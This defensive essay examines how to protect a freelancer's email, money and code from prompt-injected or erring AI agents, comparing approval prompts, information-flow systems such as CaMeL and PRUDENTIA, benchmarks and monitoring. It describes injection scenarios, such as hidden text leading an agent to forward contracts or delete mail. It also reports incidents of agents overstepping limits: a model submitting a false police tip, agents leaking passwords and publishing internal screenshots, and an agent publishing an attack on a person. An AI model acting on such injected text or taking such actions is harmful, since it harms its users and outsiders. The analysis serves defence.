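I think approval prompts should depend on an action's consequences wherever a service can identify them reliably. A payment company knows that a request will create a $400 refund, whereas a shell can't reliably predict what a script will do. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes rules that let a business require approval for refunds above a chosen amount or after too many requests, or block them outright. For agents' keys, Stripe supplies default rules that cover refunds, payouts and transfers. Chrome applies the same idea, though less reliably, when it asks for confirmation of payments and messages.

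### One task with both kinds of prompt

Suppose the developer asks her agent to fix a date error in a client's project, upload the fix and tell the client. The agent edits two files, installs a package, runs the tests twice, records the change in Git, uploads it, searches her mailbox for the client's last message and replies. In the first design, she approves each edit, command and email action separately. In the second, she approves only actions that send or delete something, spend money or change an online account.

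| Step | Command prompts | Consequence prompts | Harm she could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit two files | 2 | 0 | A bad edit, which she can usually reverse |
| Install a package | 1 | 0 | Malicious code, if she recognises the name |
| Run the tests twice | 2 | 0 | Little, because the prompt doesn't show what the tests do |
| Record the change | 1 | 0 | Little |
| Upload it to the client's project | 1 | 1 | A harmful change, if she reads it |
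| Search the mailbox | 1 | 0 | A search unrelated to the task |
| Send the reply | 1 | 1 | A leaked contract or false bank details |
| Total | 9 | 2 | |

Command prompts and consequence prompts both ask for approval before the two steps that could directly hurt the client, the email and the upload. With command prompts, the user answers eight other questions before reaching the one about the email, and the upload prompt may show only `git push`. A consequence prompt could show the name of the client's project and the changed lines.

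The one important benefit of the seven extra prompts is the chance to reject a malicious package before it runs. A sandbox protects her better, because it limits what the package can do even if she doesn't recognise the name. She would lose little by running the commands in a sandbox and saving her attention for the upload and the email.

She could still approve a harmful email. If an injected instruction made the agent attach another client's contract to the reply, the approval prompt would show the right recipient and an expected message. A list of approved recipients would not block the email either, so she would have to notice the attachment to stop it.

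## Can rules on the flow of information protect assets from a deceived agent?

Rules on the flow of information can protect some assets, but they have drawbacks. Suppose the freelance developer's agent tries to attach one client's contract to a reply to another client. A list of approved recipients wouldn't prevent this, but the developer could prevent it with a rule that lets the agent send the contract only to people already allowed to read it. Software outside the model can enforce that rule even if an attacker has completely fooled the model.

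Designers of information-flow rules assume that attackers will fool the model, so they restrict which data can reach which action. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) supports this assumption, reporting that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5. But the rules block a lot of legitimate work, and they don't ensure that an address in an email is the right one.

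### The lethal trifecta

The simplest rule, from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), is that users should avoid combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world in one agent. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has all three.

The developer's email agent has all three, because her mailbox holds private messages, strangers can write to it, and the agent can reply. GitHub's official MCP server also combined them in a single tool, which could read issues posted by strangers, open private projects and propose public changes. Even loading an image or showing the user a link counts as outside communication, because web addresses can carry data.

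Vendors usually respond to these attacks by closing the outgoing path, but Willison points out that they can't do this for users who combine tools from different suppliers. A mail reader and a web fetcher may each be safe alone, and neither supplier knows that the user has connected both to the same agent.

The trifecta covers only data theft. Suppose the developer lets an agent read and sort her mail, but not send messages or use the web. A stranger's email contains hidden text telling the agent to permanently delete everything from one client. The agent has private data and untrusted content but no way to send anything out, so only two of the trifecta's three conditions are met, but she still loses the messages if the agent obeys.

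### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers the deletion by broadening the third property. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

Deleting mail changes state, so the sorting agent has all three properties. Under Meta's rule, it can't run unsupervised. A person or some other reliable check has to approve its actions.

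Meta illustrates the choices with an imaginary email assistant. The table applies them to the developer.

| What the agent gives up | How it would handle her email | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | It reads messages only from trusted senders | A thief who has taken over a client's mailbox counts as trusted |
| Private data | It works in a test mailbox without her messages | It can't answer her clients, and might still send abuse to strangers |
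| Free action | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after she approves the draft | She approves a bad draft |

An agent can also change configuration during a session. It could research a software library on the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens a client's code. The switch has to be one-way, because any planted text the agent read on the web stays in its context.

Willison welcomed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) because it covers more than data theft. He then corrected the post to say that an agent that combines untrusted input with the ability to change state can do harm even without access to private data, although Meta's diagram marks that combination as safe. He is right. MJ Rathbun, the agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, reportedly had its own accounts and none of its operator's personal data. Such an agent would arguably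 satisfy the rule, but a stranger's text could still lead it to publish a similar attack.

Meta says the rule isn't meant to prevent an agent's own mistakes, but it would probably have helped Summer Yue. Her agent had all three properties, so it would have needed approval before deleting anything.

### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode restricts the ways data can leave, for users who want more protection. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), it limits or turns off live web access, images in responses, Deep Research, Agent Mode, file downloads, live connectors and network access from Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace. ChatGPT can still browse cached copies of pages, but no live request leaves OpenAI's network, so a web address can't carry data to an attacker's server.

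OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode in February 2026 for its enterprise, education, healthcare and teachers' plans. In June it began extending the mode to personal accounts and to business accounts that customers set up themselves. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that free users can use it too. OpenAI says most people don't need it.

The Next Web notes that hostile instructions in a cached page or an uploaded PDF can still influence ChatGPT's behaviour, so the user might get a false answer. OpenAI also warns that data could leak through enabled apps, unexpected combinations of features or new techniques.

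Apps are the most important exception for someone concerned about a mailbox. A workplace administrator can choose which apps and app actions remain available in Lockdown Mode. If a mail app separates searching from sending, the administrator could allow only searching. An app that can still send or delete messages leaves those messages exposed, however tightly web browsing is restricted.

The developer could sensibly turn the mode on to discuss a confidential contract, but she couldn't use it to make her email agent safer because it disables Agent Mode.

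### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is designed to keep the agent useful by checking each action instead of removing whole features. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), CaMeL complements a sandbox that permits email by checking where the data in each message came from.

CaMeL builds on a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. A planner that never reads untrusted text can arrange for tools to run, while a quarantined model without tools reads that text. CaMeL adds an interpreter that runs the planner's program and attaches two kinds of label to every value, one recording its sources and the other recording who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*).

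Suppose the developer tells her agent, "Send the invoice to the address in this email." CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

1. The planner sees only her sentence. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python to open the email, extract the address, fetch the invoice and send it.
2. The interpreter opens the email and stores the text in a variable, which the planner can refer to by name but can't read.
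3. The quarantined model reads the text and returns an answer, which must have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted, because it came from an untrusted email.
5. The interpreter fetches the invoice, which has its own labels.
6. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of ordinary code that checks the labels. If the policy doesn't trust the recipient, it blocks the message or asks the developer.

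If the email also contains a hidden instruction to forward all her contracts, the instruction has no effect. The planner never receives it, the planner's program has no step for forwarding contracts, and the quarantined model can't send mail.

A thief might also supply a false address, either by posing as the client or by hiding text that makes the quarantined model return one. The program would then do exactly what the developer asked, but send the invoice to the thief. DeepMind's researchers showed that Willison's original design had this flaw. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that CaMeL's label fixes it, because the policy can require approval for an unknown address.

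But a client who really has moved to a new address would produce the same labels and the same question. CaMeL can make sure the developer gets the question, but it can't determine whether the new address is really the client's. She has already said she wants the invoice to go to the address in the email, so she may well approve sending it there. Phoning the client would be a better way to check.

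Payments raise the same problem. One policy that Nikolaou and colleagues describe forbids a transfer if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. This protects the developer from a forged bill, but it also stops her agent from paying a genuine one that arrived by email.

CaMeL may also improve privacy. The company that runs the planner never needs to see the user's emails, and the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's computer.

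Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, though. DeepMind's paper lists this and the risk of tiring users with questions among the reasons that prompt injection is "not fully solved". Willison called CaMeL the first mitigation he had seen that claimed strong guarantees, but said he was nervous about anything that required ordinary users to think about security policies.

### Rules about the order of actions

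CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so they aren't well suited to rules about a whole task. A user might want her agent to make a backup before it deletes anything, or to close every support ticket it opens. CaMeLoT adds this kind of rule. It converts the planner's program into a map of every path the program could take, then checks the map before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends the planner a description of the problem and prompts it for a new plan.

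Nikolaou and colleagues tested this with seven unsafe plans for an agent that responds to security alerts. In one, the agent cut a computer off from the network without the required approval. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL couldn't easily express, so the test shows that the extra check can catch such plans but doesn't measure how often an ordinary agent would need it.

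Checking the plan before the task runs helps protect assets that are hard to restore, because a system that detects a forbidden step halfway through may already have deleted a file or sent a message. But some facts, such as who can currently read a shared document, are available only when the task runs, so CaMeLoT leaves those checks to CaMeL.

### An agent that can read before it plans

CaMeL's planner has to write its program before the system reads the email, so it can't carry out a request such as "do what the client asks in this message", where the actions depend on what the email says.

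Two systems from Microsoft relax this restriction. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced FIDES, which normally hides untrusted text from the planner but lets the planner open it. If the planner opens the text, FIDES treats its later decisions as untrusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduced PRUDENTIA, which builds on FIDES and also gives the planner the rules, so it can look for a way to finish the task without breaking them.

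PRUDENTIA mainly uses two rules. An action with consequences can go ahead if the agent decided on it before opening any untrusted text. An action that sends data out can also go ahead if every recipient is already allowed to read that data.

The second rule addresses the misplaced contract. Suppose only the developer and client A may read a contract, and only the developer and client B may read some project notes. A document based on both has only the readers they share, so only the developer may read it. If an email from client B tricked the agent into attaching client A's contract, PRUDENTIA would not send the contract without approval, even though client B is an approved recipient.

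Rules on the flow of information depend on accurate lists of who may read each item. A calendar event has invitees and a shared file has a sharing list, but a contract saved on the developer's laptop has no record of which client may see it, so she or her software would have to add one.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse untrusted text, and it treats the text as trusted if they do. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten tasks, where answering one question about the email might save the user from having to approve ten actions.

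On AgentDojo, an older benchmark, PRUDENTIA with OpenAI's o4-mini completed 73.2% of tasks and needed about 19 approvals in total, while FIDES completed 75.7% and needed about 37. With o3-mini and no approvals allowed, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1%, FIDES completed 50.1%, and an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3%.

These figures come from runs without attackers. The researchers assumed that a person would notice and reject any attack that reached an approval prompt. That assumption is doubtful, because most testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command. Endorsement also increases the damage from one bad decision. If the email with ten tasks contained a hidden eleventh, endorsing the email would let the agent carry out that task too.

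The researchers ran attacks on WASP, a benchmark with imitation GitLab and Reddit sites. None of the attacks hijacked PRUDENTIA in 84 cases with any of four models, whereas 14.6% to 61.1% succeeded against the ordinary agent, depending on the model and site. PRUDENTIA needed no approvals. But the user only asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to open the untrusted text.

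### When every label says "secret"

Labels tend to accumulate. The developer's agent might keep a file of notes based on messages from five clients and several strangers. A cautious rule would let only the developer read the notes and would bar the agent from using them to decide on any important action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up labelled as "everything" and the labels become useless.

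*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem in a simulator. The number of agents, the connections between them and the allocation of tools all affected how labels spread. Some features of the layout correlated with lost usefulness, with a coefficient of up to 0.96. This suggests that the developer could lose less usefulness by giving each client a separate agent with separate notes, although we can't tell from a simulation how much less.

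The other remedy is to relax a label when there's a good reason. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation, or a code change from a verified maintainer, might justify looser restrictions. *SPA* (2026), a system for agents that remember things between requests, keeps separate labels for secrecy and trustworthiness, so a client's contract can be secret without being trustworthy. When two values are combined, the result gets the stricter secrecy label and the lower trust label.

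Popular personal agents are far from using rules on information flow. Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw and three similar agents all put trusted and untrusted data into the same model context. NVIDIA's NemoClaw was one of the four, so its sandbox didn't keep the two kinds of data separate.

### What the benchmarks found

Researchers have tested most of these defences on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office environments. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 combinations of a user's task with an attacker's. Researchers measure how often the agent finishes the user's task and how often it carries out the attacker's.

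CaMeL achieved a near-zero attack success rate on AgentDojo while still completing many tasks, but it also blocks some legitimate ones. In a newer test, Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and CaMeLoT with Claude Haiku 4.5 on all 97 tasks without any attacks. CaMeL completed 49 tasks and CaMeLoT 51. Both systems blocked the same 17 tasks because the plans broke a security rule. In another 22, both allowed a plan that didn't do what the user wanted. A stronger model would probably do better on those.

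AgentDojo is also too easy for systems that plan everything in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after seeing new information. AgentDojo's environments contain few helpful instructions from third parties, so a defence can do well by ignoring every instruction it finds. On a real shopping site, an agent that ignored "please log in first" could not check out.

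AgentDyn, their successor to AgentDojo, has 60 longer tasks involving shopping, GitHub and daily life, with 560 attack cases. Every task requires the agent to adapt its plan and follow a helpful instruction that it comes across while working. The table shows selected results, all using GPT-4o except those for Meta SecAlign.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
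|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| PIGuard, a filter for injected text | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| DRIFT, which makes a plan but can revise it | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no work, so by these measures it did no better than switching the agent off. This is partly because CaMeL fixes its program at the start, and Li and colleagues included only tasks for which a fixed program isn't enough. *AutoDojo* (2026), another successor to AgentDojo, left CaMeL out of its tests on AgentDyn because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each set of tasks.

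The zero still reflects a real limit. *AutoDojo* sorts AgentDyn's 60 tasks by how much the user leaves open. Only 18 are fully specified, while 30 lack a detail, such as an address, and 12 leave the action itself open. People often use an agent because they don't want to specify everything, and a stranger's text can influence the parts they leave out.

The attack figures are less informative about current agents. Li and colleagues highlighted older models because newer ones were probably trained on the standard attack, and they acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models. Testing with fixed attacks can also make a defence look much stronger than it is. Willison recounts in *New prompt injection papers* that researchers who adapted their attacks to 12 published defences broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences had originally been reported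 to keep attack success rates near zero.

### What the benchmarks count as harm

AgentDojo and AgentDyn decide whether an attack succeeded by checking the final state of the imitation environment, according to *Heads of Security* (2026). For example, if the attacker wanted a transfer to a certain account, the software checks for that transfer. This method is objective and easy to repeat, but it can miss cases where a deceived agent got a detail wrong.

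*Render Before Reading* (2026) therefore also counted attempts, including calls to the right tool with the wrong details. No attack succeeded in trials with the usual instructions, but that result could also mislead, because the agent often put off financial actions whose details were unclear. Such an agent may also delay its owner's payments, and an owner who tells it to stop asking could make it less safe.

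Together, the benchmarks cover several of the developer's assets, including email, bank accounts, online shopping and code projects. But an attack success rate counts every successful attack equally, whether it sends a harmless message or steals a contract. It also ignores whether the harm can be undone, so moving a message to the trash and sending it to a thief would each count as one success.

Benchmarks largely omit damage to reputation. They can check whether an agent sent a false invoice, but not whether the client paid it or stopped trusting the developer. They count harm to outsiders like Shambaugh only if a researcher made it the attacker's goal. Attack success rates cover only harm caused by an attacker, so they wouldn't include Yue's deleted messages or Nik Pash's mistaken cryptocurrency transfer.

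### What evidence a claim of protection needs

A company might test an agent in imitation accounts and then advertise it as safe for real ones. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) provides a way to judge that step. It uses "sandbox" for a controlled test environment, which is broader than the boundary around an agent's commands. A claim about such a test should state the system tested, the environment, the assumptions, the cases used and the degree of uncertainty. A claim about real use needs its own support.

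The framework has 15 dimensions of evidence, including whether the test records what happened, whether others can repeat it, whether it limits possible harm, whether it includes credible attacks and whether its results carry over to real use. Reviewers grade each one as absent, weak, moderate or strong. They then pick out the dimensions that the claim can't do without and apply a weakest-link rule:

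*L(D) = the minimum of e(d), over every dimension d that claim D needs*

Here *e(d)* is the grade for one dimension and *L(D)* is the highest grade the whole claim can have. Excellent records can't make up for a missing test of real accounts.

Singh and colleagues apply the rule to agents that do well on WebArena and ToolSandbox, two benchmarks of web and tool use. These tests have strong records and are easy to repeat, but they provide only weak evidence about attacks and real consequences, and no evidence that anything would contain the harm if the agent had real accounts. The grade for the claim "this agent can safely use real accounts" is therefore "absent". The tests support only the claim that the agent can complete tasks with the access it had in the test.

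AgentDojo and AgentDyn would probably cover attacks better, because they include hundreds, but they would still have the same gap for real accounts. PRUDENTIA's result on WASP supports a claim about commenting and upvoting on two imitation sites, provided the software correctly labels what strangers have written. It doesn't show that the developer could safely connect her mailbox.

The weakest-link rule is strict, and its grades depend on judgement. It doesn't produce a probability of harm, and the researchers warn that strong grades on every dimension wouldn't prove a system safe. But it makes omissions hard to hide behind a good average, which is useful because companies in this field often publish one impressive attack rate.

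To support a claim that an agent won't leak the developer's contracts, a tester could set up a mailbox with the developer's mail provider, fill it with invented contracts, and give the agent the same permissions the developer would. The attackers would need time to adapt, and the tester would have to record every message and file that left and how much ordinary work the agent finished. Varonis's Gmail tests came closer to this than the benchmarks did, but they didn't include success rates.

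## What would monitoring look like if it watched assets?

Monitoring that watched assets would record changes to the user's email, money and accounts, while a sandbox's log mostly records what happened on the machine. The freelance developer needs a record of what happened to her assets even if she has set narrow permissions and information-flow rules, because both still allow some harmful actions.

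These records help most when somebody sees them early. In 2026 an AI model sent a false murder tip to a police website, and its maker took 72 days to find out.

### Two records of the same email

Suppose the developer's agent answers a client in the morning. In the afternoon, a stranger's email tricks it into forwarding a contract.

| Record | Morning reply | Forwarded contract |
|---|---|---|
| Commands run | None | None |
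| Project files opened | None | None |
| Network connection | Encrypted, to the mail provider | Encrypted, to the mail provider |
| Recipient | A client of two years | An address she has never written to |
| Attachment | None | A contract with a different client |
| Place in the conversation | Answers that day's message | Forwards a message from March |

A log of the whole laptop would contain only the first three rows, which are identical for both emails. The sandbox's own log would probably contain nothing, because email connectors normally run outside it. The other three rows come from the mailbox, and each gives her a reason to investigate.

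Some harmful emails look normal in the mailbox too, such as a reply to the right client with another client's contract attached. False bank details in a real invoice are even harder to detect, because someone has to compare them with earlier invoices.

A sandbox log is much better than a record of asset changes for detecting a malicious package that opens an SSH key and tries to contact an unknown server. A user would want both records.

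### Changes that outlast the agent

Some small account changes should always trigger an alert. If a deceived agent creates a rule that forwards copies of the developer's incoming mail to a thief, the thief will keep receiving her mail, including password-reset links, until the developer deletes the rule. A new access token or SSH key on her code-hosting account can also give a thief lasting access.

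She might create a forwarding rule once in several years, so an alert for each new one would rarely interrupt her. She sends email all day, so she would want alerts only for unusual messages, such as an attachment sent to a new address. Payment alerts should show the payee and the amount, and alerts for anything the agent publishes should show where it went and whether strangers can see it.

### What OpenAI records

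OpenAI has described how it monitors its own employees' use of Codex. Ordinary security logs show that a process started, a file changed or a program attempted a connection. Codex's logs can also record the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results, MCP server use, and the connections that the network proxy allowed or denied.

When a security tool on an employee's computer reports unusual behaviour by Codex, an AI triage agent examines the original request and Codex's actions in these records, then passes its analysis to the security team. The aim is to separate expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from cases that need closer investigation.

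The agent's log is a big improvement on a list of processes. If the agent used an email connector, the log can show the request that led to it and the result. But the review OpenAI describes starts with an alert from the computer, and a forwarded contract may not cause one, though OpenAI may well have separate alarms on its email accounts. The mailbox's log can also show what a forwarding rule does after the agent has finished, which the agent's log can't.

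### The false police tip

Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026, the model reached a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it filled in the form as someone who might have information about a case.

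Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model left the name and contact fields empty. The site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who found it in the site's records only after Anthropic told them.

Anthropic learned of the tip on 28 September, according to Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*. It notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), or 8 October, according to Landymore. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". If the 7 October date is right, detection took 72 days and reporting took nine.

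A network log would have been little help, because the model's task was to visit random websites. A list of the forms the model submitted to outside organisations would have been much shorter, and a murder tip should have stood out on it. Preventing test runs from submitting real forms would have been better still. Prokerala reports that Anthropic has since restricted some types of internet access during testing.

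Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form among four kinds of unintended behaviour, and describes the real-world impact of the cases it found as minimal. The tip does seem to have had minimal impact, but mostly because of the police site's spam filter. Anthropic lost no data or money, so monitoring that covered only its own assets would have missed the case. The people at risk were detectives, who might have wasted time on the tip, and a victim's family.

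### Passwords exposed over ten sessions

The second case involves secrets inside a company. In *'I leaked secrets'*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that a coding assistant exposed production passwords, which open live systems, and tokens for HR systems after repeatedly reading entire configuration files over ten sessions. Udinmwen also describes an assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the computer's variables instead and leaked live passwords.

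Coding agents routinely read configuration files, so ten such reads would look ordinary in a file log. A record organised by password would show the same password appearing in session after session. Software could search each transcript for known passwords as soon as the session ended, so the owner could replace an exposed password after the first session instead of the tenth.

Udinmwen says that agents lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings. A warning in one conversation has no effect on the next if the agent starts without it. Hiding the secrets from the agent, as a credential broker does, would have been more reliable than warning it.

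### Screenshots in public

A leak from September 2026 shows how one well-chosen alert could replace a lot of searching. Developers had asked coding agents to attach screenshots of their changes for colleagues to review. GitHub's command-line program couldn't attach images, so the agents created public repositories, put the screenshots there and linked to them. Glow's *PixelLeak* counts more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations. The images included billing records (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*).

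Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, gives two reasons why companies missed the leak. In 93% of cases, the repository was under an employee's personal username, which checks of the company's own GitHub pages don't cover. Scanners that search for leaked passwords also read only text, so they don't check screenshots.

An alert whenever an agent created a public repository could have caught these leaks without anyone examining an image. But the alert would have had to cover employees' personal accounts, and many employees would reasonably object to that. The freelance developer doesn't have this problem because the account is her own. A token limited to her client's project should also have stopped an agent from creating the repository.

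### Tools for catching and undoing harm

**Separate identities** make every other record easier to interpret. If the agent has its own login, or at least its own labelled token, the developer can see whether she or the agent acted and set different alarms for each. An email sent at 3 a.m. might be unusual for her but normal for the agent.

**Decoy credentials** are fake keys or passwords that no legitimate program has a reason to use. She could put a fake cloud key in a settings file and register the key with a service that reports any attempt to log in with it. The key gives no access to anything, but if a thief copies the file and tries it, she gets an alert and knows to replace her real keys.

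A decoy key may trigger an alert only after the thief has used real ones. If the file holds four real keys and one decoy, and the thief tries them in random order, he'll use two real keys on average before reaching the decoy. A thief who recognises the decoy, or sells the file without trying the keys, sets off no alarm. Decoys also don't detect misuse, because an agent tricked into forwarding a contract uses the user's real mailbox and touches no decoy.

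**Limits on volume** suit harms that grow with repetition. If a connector had capped deletions at 20 an hour, Summer Yue would have had at most 20 emails to restore in the first hour instead of hundreds. Reaching the limit can also trigger an alert. But the limit has to be in the connector or the mail service, not in the agent's instructions.

**Delayed sending** would let her stop a leak instead of only detecting it. The connector could hold any message with an attachment or a new recipient for 15 minutes and notify her. She could cancel the message in that time, but if she were asleep, the contract would still go out. She could require approval instead, but then her clients would wait until morning for every such message sent overnight. Gmail's undo option lasts at most 30 seconds, which is too short for someone who isn't watching the agent.

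Recoverable deletion lets users undo an agent's mistakes, as long as the agent can't also empty the trash or delete the backups. It works well for mail, files and code.

**Quick revocation** limits how long the harm continues. The user should be able to use her phone to cancel the agent's access to her mailbox, code host and card, without first finding out which one it misused. Afterwards she has to check for anything the agent left behind, such as an email forwarding rule, which remains after the mailbox token is cancelled.

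| Tool | Assets it suits | What it does | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | Email, code, reputation | Helps detect | Shows who acted, not whether the act was harmful |
| Decoy credential | Passwords, keys and tokens | Detects theft | Nobody tries the decoy |
| Volume limit | Email, money, large collections of data | Prevents part of the harm and detects the rest | One message is enough |
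| Delayed sending | Email, public posts, payments | Prevents, if someone checks in time | Nobody looks, or the message is urgent |
| Recoverable deletion | Email, files, code | Repairs | The agent can delete the copy too |
| Quick revocation | Every connected account | Prevents further harm | Earlier harm and leftover settings remain |

Delay and recoverable deletion probably give the developer the most protection for the effort, because neither depends on software detecting an attack. Decoys are easy enough to add as well.

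### When an alert comes too late

A late alert is more useful for some assets than for others. In the NemoClaw test, the warning came after the settings file had leaked, but an owner who saw the warning could still have replaced the keys. After a contract leaks, an alert only lets the developer warn the client.

This is a good reason to focus prevention on confidential documents and rely more on detection for credentials. Current practice is often the reverse, with scanners that check thoroughly for passwords but not for contracts or pictures of billing pages.

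### Too many alerts

Alerts also take up the developer's attention. Suppose one in 10,000 of the agent's emails is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful emails while wrongly flagging 1% of good ones. Over 10,000 emails, it would raise about 100 false alarms and probably catch the one harmful email. If the agent sends 20 emails a day, the developer would get an alert about every five days. She would soon learn to dismiss them, much as people learn to approve permission prompts.

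Large companies have the same problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. A person spending one minute on each would need more than 75 working years to read them. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

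A filter based on connections left 9.2 million transcripts to review for four incidents. Anthropic made the filter broad on purpose, which was sensible for a search after the fact. For daily alerts, it is better to start with rare account events, such as a new forwarding rule or a new public repository, because they are unusual even before a model judges them.

### The monitor's own copy

A log of the developer's email can hold much of what a thief wants from her mailbox. If it stores whole messages, it copies her clients' contracts to a place they don't know about and that she may protect less carefully.

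Records of agents' work have already leaked secrets. Claude Code's "Don't Ask Again" option saves a user's approvals in a local settings file. According to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026), the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public repositories. It found another 1,160 in shared settings, stored project histories, and agents' chat transcripts. These files existed for convenience, but a monitoring log that records full commands or conversations would collect the same secrets.

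The developer could record less. For most of the alerts described here, the log needs only the time, the recipient, the name and size of any attachment, and which identity sent the message. It could also store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, so she could later confirm which contract was sent without keeping a second copy. She should delete old entries and keep the log where the agent can't read or change it, since a deceived agent could otherwise leak or erase it.

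Someone reading even this shorter log could learn who her clients are and when she talks to them, but not that an invoice contains the wrong bank details. Companies also tend to find other uses for logs. OpenAI uses its Codex logs to study how employees adopt the product and which tools they use. That is fairly harmless, but an employer could use the same records to judge them.

The mail provider is probably best placed to do most of this monitoring. It already stores the messages, so it can check them without a second copy, and it can hold a suspicious message before sending it. Banks have the same advantage with payments. The developer would still depend on her provider to distinguish the agent's actions from hers and to offer alerts for the events she cares about.
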